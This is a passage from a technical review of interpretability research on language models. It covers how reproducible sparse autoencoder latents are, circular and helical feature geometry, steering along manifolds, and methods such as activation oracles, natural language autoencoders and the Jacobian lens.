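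An algorithm paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A pair counted as shared if it appeared in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

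The shared latents can't be a coincidence, because in 768 dimensions even the closest of 32,768 random vectors would typically have a cosine below 0.2 with a given direction. But agreement between seeds only shows that training on these activations tends to produce a latent. SAEs trained on the activations of a model with random weights could also agree, for example on latents for single words.

When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. The much higher observed share suggests that there is a core of latents that appear in most runs and a large group that appear in only one.

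Some of these unshared latents are easy to interpret. One fired on definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91 for accuracy. Its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.27 and a label about punctuation and connecting words. A latent may lack a counterpart because the other SAE failed to learn a real feature, or because the latent is only one of many possible ways to divide up the activations.

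SAEs with larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. This contrasts with the result on artificial data, where TopK recovered the most features. Two SAEs could also agree because they make the same mistake, such as absorbing a general feature into the same specific latents.

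A shared seed can by itself make SAEs learn some of the same features. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They warn that similarities between the dictionaries of neighbouring layers in that collection probably depend on the shared seed.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE was missing information that the added latents supply. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

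The test used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, adding latents with no counterpart above a cosine similarity of 0.7 in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error. Leask and colleagues added these new latents and then exchanged groups of overlapping ones, moving in steps from 768 to 12,288 latents. The error fell on average at each step. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, although the number of latents counted as new depends on the cosine threshold, which was 0.4 for Gemma.

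A larger dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the model's basic features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, so only one has to fire. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information. In real SAEs, Leask and colleagues found latents in larger dictionaries that each resembled several latents in smaller ones.

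Leask and colleagues also used a second SAE to break down decoder vectors, which produced the parts of the "Einstein" latent described in the previous section. This second SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so the parts it finds may not be the units the model uses either. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

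### Whether the benchmarks can detect better dictionaries

Two SAEs can have similar scores because they are equally good or because the benchmark is too crude to detect a difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. For a difference between two single runs to be reliable, it has to be about 0.035 on sparse probing with one latent and 0.016 on interpretability.

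The trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029 on sparse probing. That gap would be too small to trust in single runs, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three. A newer version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and lowers the threshold for a trustworthy gap to 0.004, so repeating the comparison with it would give a much clearer answer.

To check whether the scores measure what they should, Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Sparse probing for single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the dictionary matched the true directions, so it carries some information about quality. However, when the probes could use 16 latents, they classified single features with over 99% accuracy on nearly all the SAEs, even though the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.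 A trained and a frozen SAE with equal scores could therefore also differ in how closely they match the true features.

Two other tests in the collection were much worse. One removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading association, such as the one between being a doctor and being male. This test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other removes latents for one category, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for related categories still work. With 500 latents removed, its scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test.

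He could not check interpretability or causal editing this way, because artificial features have no meaning in language. When he compared four similar SAEs, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish them, and 4 of those 7 were measures of reconstruction.

### Latents that disappear when the wording changes

A latent that represents a meaning should stay active when someone rephrases the text. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. In an SAE with 3,072 latents, common latents stayed active 99.8% of the time, but rare ones only 65%. In an SAE with 12,288 latents and more of them allowed to fire, these figures fell to 95.6% and 58.5%.

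Varying the two settings separately showed that the number of firing latents was responsible. Raising it from 32 to 128 reduced the figure for rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, while dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as more latents fired, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would favour less stable latents.

Latents disappear because of the cutoff that decides which ones can fire. If an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring latents and the top three scores are 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00, a rewording that lowers the second score by just 0.02 removes that latent. In the largest SAE, 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff disappeared after a rewording, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Some rare latents may also track particular words, and these should disappear when a rewording removes those words.

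Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. This raised the figure for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction. The objective makes the latents more practical to use, but if researchers train an SAE to give the same latents for two wordings, its stability no longer shows that the model represents both wordings in the same way.

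### Comparing edits of equal strength

Causal tests have a similar problem, since an edit may look more effective only because it is larger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, examined how to make edits comparable. They kept the dictionary fixed and calculated the latent strengths in two ways, with the SAE's own encoder and with an optimisation that refits them. They then transferred a group of latents between sentences with singular and plural subjects and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are".

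Two edits can be scaled to have the same length or to change the model's next-token probabilities by the same total amount. On 304 new sentence inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, edits based on the encoder changed the preferred verb in 175 cases. When the lengths matched, the refitted edits failed to change the verb in 11 of those cases and changed it in one other. When the effects on the probabilities matched, the refitted edits gave the same preferred verb as the encoder-based edits on every input.

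Neither method was always best. In a small test on "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token position gave the closest agreement. Matching the effect on the probabilities requires knowing the model's output for the sentence being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. Their study shows that a comparison between a trained SAE and a frozen one could depend on how the researcher sets the strength of the edits, but it does not test whether the latents are real.

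### Evidence that a feature is the model's own

Suppose a latent appears to represent plural subjects. An accurate label and a well-reconstructed activation would not be enough to attribute this feature to the model. A stronger case would combine several tests:

- The latent should fire on most sentences with plural subjects and few others, including new texts and rewordings. A sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" is useful because the noun closest to the verb is singular.
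- It should clearly outperform the best latent in an SAE of the same size trained on a random copy of the model, and the best latent in an SAE with a frozen encoder. The researcher must search all three dictionaries equally thoroughly, so that each has the same opportunity for a lucky match.
- A similar latent should appear with different seeds and dictionary sizes. If it appears only once, it may still be real, but the researcher needs other evidence for it.
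- Changing its strength should shift the model between "is" and "are" more than an equally strong edit along a random direction or a latent from a frozen SAE. The researcher should report how she matched the edits and check that other behaviour stays the same.

Agreement between seeds cannot replace the comparison with a random model or the causal test. None of the studies above ran all these tests on the same latents, and a result for one latent does not automatically apply to the other latents in its dictionary.

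## Circles, curves and other features with more than one dimension

An SAE latent has one direction and one strength, which suits a property that a text can have to a greater or lesser degree. But the days of the week form a cycle, and a model needs at least two dimensions to represent it. A researcher who looks at one latent at a time may not notice that these dimensions belong together.

### Why a week needs a circle

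Suppose a model placed the days of the week along a single direction, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on up to Sunday at 6. Sunday and Monday would be the furthest apart, although they are neighbours. Adding 3 would correctly take Monday to Thursday, but it would take Friday from 4 to 7, where there is no day. Reordering the days doesn't help, because a line can't loop back to its start as the week does.

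In two dimensions, the days can go around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k has the position

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Each day is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees from the next, so "three days after" is a rotation by 154.3 degrees, whatever the starting day. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, or (−0.90, −0.43). Adding 154.3 degrees gives 360 degrees, which is Monday's position, (1, 0).

A single matrix can carry out this rotation, and the circle lies in an ordinary plane of the latent space. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects only the claim that every feature is a single direction, not linear representations altogether.

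### Features that cannot be split

A plane can also hold two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into simpler ones. A reducible feature is separable if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, and a mixture if its parts are never active together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

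Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. To test for separability, they rotate the axes through 1,000 angles, estimate how much information one coordinate gives about the other at each angle, and keep the lowest value. To test for a mixture, they look for the narrow band across the plane that contains the largest share of the points. A circle scores high on the separability test because its coordinates constrain each other at every angle. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the first coordinate is 0, the second must be 1 or −1.

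Engels and colleagues looked for candidate multidimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE decoder vectors by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations using only the latents in one group and examined the result with PCA. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century showed circles with their members in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two tests combined, though the months ranked 105th under another formula for combining the tests. The researchers had already picked out these groups by eye, and they don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

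High scores on these tests do not establish a circle. Seven tight clusters scattered over a plane could also score well, because one coordinate would usually identify the cluster and therefore the other coordinate. Times between the days provide better evidence. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" fell closer to Sunday than "Monday" did, and "very late on Monday" fell closer to Tuesday. The other days followed the same pattern.

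### Changing the day inside the model

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have a clear circle without being able to calculate with it.

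For the two better models, the researchers reduced the activation at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a circle in that five-dimensional space. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

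Intervening on the circle usually also worked better than swapping all five principal components. But the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part could still encode the original day, so the comparison is biased in favour of the circle. A more informative test moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

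The plane from the SAE search also worked, although nobody had fitted it to these questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in this plane made the new answer score 2.01 points higher than the old one, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When the researchers applied both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

### A helix for addition

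Numbers have a size, but their digits also repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent a number a with one straight direction and several circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the activations. With only one circle, this would be an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring.

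Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as on a clock. To add 27 and 48 on the circle with period 10, add their angles of 252 and 288 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of numbers that end in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 172.8 degrees, which add up to 270 degrees, the position of 75.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition through the layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

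To test the helix, the researchers gave the model a problem with one number changed, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points. Substituting the original number's real activation raised it by 8.34 points, an approximation from the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. The helix also fitted numbers that were not used to fit it.

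The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks: whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On multiplication, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65. The activations must therefore contain information about numbers that the helix does not capture.

Repeating patterns are also weak evidence on their own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and even in how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had a stronger period-10 pattern, but a linear probe could not identify a number's last digit from them better than chance. For the transformer, the probe's Cohen's kappa was 85%, where 0% is chance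 and 100% is perfect. In the LSTM, the average embeddings for different last digits were far apart, but numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped.

Even in models that can add, the visible circles may be only part of the mechanism. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared the circles with subspaces chosen for their causal effect on the model's answers. The directions closest to the periodic pattern accounted for most of the effect in Llama 3.1-8B, but less than half of it in Gemma 4-12B.

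### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. If a line holds 50 characters and already has 42, the word "tin" still fits but "aluminum", with the space before it, does not. The model receives only tokens, so it has to count characters, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

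When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can do this even when the averages don't lie on a straight line, if the curve advances steadily in one direction as it twists.

PCA tends to produce curves whenever activations change smoothly, so interventions provide stronger evidence. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Moving an activation within those dimensions to the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

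The curve is useful because an attention head compares two vectors by transforming them with learned matrices and taking their dot product. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the result would be proportional to count × width, so it would rise steadily as the line filled up, without a peak near the end. On a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two points, so it is highest when that angle is zero.

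Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads transformed them, the similarity was close to 1 for matching pairs. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

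One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several with different offsets, which together give a clear estimate of the remaining space. Near the end of the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a position with a line break above one without 91% of the time.

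The extra dimensions also help the model distinguish neighbouring counts. If 150 points were well separated along a single line, some vectors would have to be very long, and the model's normalisation steps would remove much of the difference in length. A winding curve can separate the points while keeping the vectors similar in length.

### What distance along a curve measures

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of how such curves relate to what they represent. It defines a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days between each pair. If every value has its own direction, and the direction changes continuously with the value, the representation must have the same basic shape as the feature. For example, dates must form a closed loop,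 although the loop can bend.

To relate the distances, the theory also assumes that, for values close together, cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between them. For directions u and v of length 1,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

A small change in the feature's value therefore gives a proportional step along the curve, so the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the distance covered in the feature. The length of a straight line through the latent space is not guaranteed to be proportional to that distance.

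In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart than early ones, so a timeline with evenly spaced years did not fit. Distances based on log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues introduced the logarithm after the evenly spaced timeline had failed, so it still needs testing on other models.

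They also found that the weekday circle in Mistral 7B bends up and down in a third dimension, which a flat plot hides. The days form a loop in the right order, but not an exact circle. For dates and colours, the theory fitted well only when the researchers kept just the first few principal components, even though the ones they discarded often had clear structure too.

### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

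An SAE could describe the weekday circle with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down. It would need both directions on each axis because a latent's strength cannot be negative. Most days would then need two active latents. With seven latents, one for each day, only one has to be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours seven. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points from a circle slightly reduced their loss by covering it with more latents, each active less often.

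Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, the same small group of latents describes the whole curve.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents share the curve, and no small group is enough to describe it.

Five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B mostly showed dilution, meaning that they used many more latents to reconstruct a curve than it has dimensions. Among latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar division in Claude, where ten features with overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, covered the curve for character count. Someone who labelled these features separately could mistake them for ten different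 quantities.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why SAEs with different random seeds learn different latents, since they can divide the same curve in different places. This could explain some of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose measured, but they did not test how many of the unmatched latents belong to curves.

Putting the pieces back together is difficult. If the weekdays lie on a circle, the latents for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, so grouping by direction may separate them. They also rarely fire on the same token, so looking for latents that fire together may fail as well. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

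p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J(i, j) s(i) s(j) + Σ h(i) s(i))

Here s(i) is 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it does not, and h(i) accounts for how often it fires overall. J(i, j) is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than the other latents would explain, and negative if they fire together less often. The method treats a large value of either sign as evidence that two latents belong to the same structure.

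In a small test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising model's couplings (J) separated the three groups clearly, while cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not. The probability that one latent fires when another does is a simpler measure and worked about as well, so this test does not show that the Ising model is necessary.

When applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a new group related to imprecision in scientific measurements, which remains a hypothesis until a causal test shows that the model uses it. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing. Their results still suggest that Engels and colleagues found so few circles partly because they grouped latents by cosine similarity.

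### Maps of places and times

Some proposed shapes are maps of the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations for the names of places and events. The probes could predict dates, and their predicted latitudes and longitudes formed a recognisable world map. The researchers presented these results as evidence that Llama-2 had learned a model of the world.

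*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests the simpler explanation that the words used around a place name reveal where the place is. Static word embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word, reproduced much of the result on the same data. The language models did better, mostly at putting places in the right country and historical figures in the right century, and much less at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Static vectors for Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people or places that share a name, matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

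A probe that reads coordinates therefore doesn't show that the model has a map. Prieto and colleagues' network for the relative positions of cities is stronger evidence, because it could not rely on co-occurrence and needed the map directions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports both probes and causal interventions for the positions of objects in artificial scenes. The interventions test whether the model uses the positions, which the world map result leaves open.

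### Telling a used curve from a picture

Engels and colleagues cite an earlier study that found numbers from 0 to 100 arranged in a U-shape inside a language model. The shape was real, but the model did not use it. To make a convincing case for a curve, researchers need evidence about its dimensions, its shape and its effect on the model's behaviour.

Irreducibility tests check that a multidimensional feature is more than two independent or alternating features. Its shape needs a separate check. With only seven weekdays and thousands of dimensions, a linear map can usually place the average activations for the days on a circle in any order. Engels and colleagues limited this problem by reducing the activations to five dimensions. A stricter test is to fit the curve with some values held out, then check whether those values fall in the right places.

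Comparing several shapes also helps. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) scores how well lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters fit the same activations, which shows whether a circle fits better than the alternatives. A good score doesn't explain where the shape comes from. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces such circles to patterns in text, which a later section discusses.

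Testing whether the curve affects behaviour requires moving activations along it. On the weekday circle, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from every day. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model uses the circle, moving activations along this second path should change its answers in that order.

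In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared curved and straight paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activation for each answer and moved along it in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through neighbouring values in order. On straight paths, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single valid answer.

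Steering activations in a straight line can also change the spread of a model's predictions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) started from activations that made a model predict numbers around 300, with a standard deviation of 100, and steered them towards a mean of 500. The straight path reached the new mean but made the predictions much more spread out, while the path along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100.

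Part of Wurgaft and colleagues' result follows from how they fit the curve. It passes through the average activation for each day between the endpoints, and putting Tuesday's average activation into the model should make it answer "Tuesday". Leaving Tuesday out when fitting the curve would make the test harder.

Their reverse experiment avoids this problem. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities, which also form a loop for weekdays, and then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow that loop. Although they targeted only the outputs, the activations they found traced the bends of the original activation curve.

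## Asking the model to describe points in its own space

A researcher who has found a direction, a latent or a curve still has to work out what it represents. Some methods do this by putting a vector into a language model and reading its output. The model can produce a fluent description of any vector, even a meaningless one, so these methods need null baselines at least as much as other methods do.

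### Moving an activation into another prompt

The simplest method is the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer directly by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranked list of tokens.

*Patchscopes* (2024) generalised this idea. The researcher runs a source prompt and records the activation at one position and layer. She then runs a target prompt, replaces the activation at one of its positions with the recorded one, and lets the model continue. For example, the target prompt could repeat a few words in pairs, such as "cat cat, hello hello", and end with a placeholder. If the recorded activation comes from "Lima", the model will probably continue with "Lima". A target prompt that asks for a description would produce a different kind of answer from the same activation.

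The source and target can differ in prompt, position, layer and model. The logit lens is a special case of this procedure. SelfIE, another method from 2024, also inserts activations into a prompt that asks the model to explain them.

Neither method trains the model for the task. During training, the model was never given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so a description may be poor only because the vector did not suit the prompt or the layer.

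### Training a model to explain activations

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training data as question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and web text from which the oracle predicts the tokens before or after a series of activations. The last task needs no labels. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that even narrowly trained oracles could handle questions unlike those in their training, and that adding more varied tasks consistently improved them.

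In one demonstration, developers fine-tuned a model to play a game in which it hints at a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the aim of the game and the word.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, replace the list of latents in an SAE with a passage of English. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the two parts. The verbaliser receives an activation z through a placeholder in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector ẑ. The verbaliser's reward is

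r = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

For vectors of length 1, the reward is minus the squared distance between the original and its reconstruction. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 to the original gets a reward of −0.2, and one with a cosine of 0.5 gets −1. Calculating the reward doesn't require knowing the correct description in advance.

For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60–80% of the variance in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this figure measures how closely the reconstructed vectors match the originals, not whether the descriptions are true. If the verbaliser always wrote "a letter to a sailor" for legal texts, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for, and the score would not drop. The verbaliser and reconstructor are both language models that already associate words with their ordinary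 meanings, which makes such a code less likely but does not rule it out.

A description can also mix claims that help the reconstruction with claims that don't. A researcher could check this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. Even a claim that helps might work as a code word, so she would still need to check it against the text or the model's behaviour.

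### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no trained explainer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find what an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each output of a function for a small change in each input. For layer l, the lens uses the average

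J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The lens then turns an activation h into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J(l) h))

Here U is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalisation. With J(l) set to the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

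A two-dimensional example shows what the matrix adds. Let the unembedding of "the" be (1, 0) and that of "spider" be (0, 1), and suppose that the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. The logit lens decodes the activation (1, 0) as "the". The J-lens first swaps the coordinates, giving (0, 1), which it decodes as "spider". Averaging over many texts matters because the Jacobian for a single text would also reflect how the concept is used in that text.

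When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, a swap made the corresponding new answer the most likely in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

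To test whether the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the effect probably did not come from an answer contained in the concept vector.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tried a similar prompt on Google's open 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. "Spiders" was the top word in the J-lens at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the J-lens works earlier in the network, but it is evidence from only one prompt.

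### A small part of the activation

J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the latent space, so combinations of them can reach practically any point in it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with strengths of zero or more. This set is a collection of narrow cones, not a single region or subspace.

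In the middle layers, a typical activation contained about 25 J-lens vectors, counted until adding another improved the fit no more than a random direction would. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

The J-space part of a concept's vector is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers obtained concept vectors without using the lens and split each into a J-space part, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and used one part or the other to swap in a different item. When both parts were scaled to the same size, the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

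The lens selects directions that affect later words, so some link with the model's reports is built into the method. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test. On 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part produced the new answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space coordinates for the concept at their original values.

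Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the brain activity that a person can describe and control. The comparison draws on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. The study finds some similar functions in Claude but takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

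A map based on the J-lens would leave out structure that models use, such as the character counts Claude uses to decide where to break lines. When Sonnet 4.5 continued wrapped text, almost no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

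The lens also has only one vector per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of a whole phrase and compares it with the activation.

### Definitions for random points

All these methods start with activations from real text. Researchers can also insert a point that corresponds to no text. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023) did this in the embedding space of GPT-J, which has 50,257 tokens and 4,096 dimensions.

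The embeddings lie about 2 from the origin and about 1 from their mean, which is itself 1.718 from the origin. In high dimensions, the distances from almost any cloud of points to a fixed reference point are nearly equal, so the embeddings form a thin shell around each of these points. If their deviations from the mean are perpendicular to the mean, their distance from the origin is √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99, so the shell around the mean implies the one around the origin. mwatkins first described the embeddings as lying where two shells intersect, and drew the intersection as a ring. A commenter got the same two shells from a single random cloud, and mwatkins accepted that training had not produced them.

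The large mean needs an explanation, because independent random vectors centred on the origin would average to nearly zero. It also implies an average cosine of about 1.718² / 1.99² = 0.75 between two tokens, which is strong anisotropy of the kind described earlier.

To explore the space between tokens, mwatkins moved set distances, from 0 to 10,000, from the mean in random directions and put each resulting vector in place of the word in a prompt asking for a typical definition. The definitions repeatedly featured people who do not belong to some group, holes, and small round or flat objects. They were most varied at distances of about 5 to 10, well beyond the real tokens. mwatkins suggested that the definitions formed a crude ontology arranged in layers around the mean.

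A follow-up by the same author covered fifteen other open base models (models not trained as assistants), with 50 points at each distance. Many of the themes reappeared. For example, "a person who is not a member of the clergy" appeared in nine of the sixteen models, and the equivalent definition for the Mormon Church appeared in eight.

### Why the definitions repeat

GPT-J normalises a vector before its layers use it, which removes most information about its length and leaves its direction. The direction changes with distance from the mean. A random step from the mean is almost perpendicular to it, so a point at distance d makes an angle with the mean whose tangent is about d/1.718, where 1.718 is the length of the mean. The angle is about 3 degrees at a distance of 0.1, 30 degrees at 1, 80 degrees at 10 and 89 degrees at 100.

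All points very close to the mean therefore give the first layer almost the same input. So do points at distances of 100 and 10,000 along any one direction. Very long vectors also barely change direction as they pass through the network. Adding a vector of length 10 to one of length 10,000 turns it by less than a tenth of a degree. Layers of definitions at extreme distances could therefore come from normalisation rather than from any learned organisation. Normalisation does not explain why the definitions mention clergy or holes.

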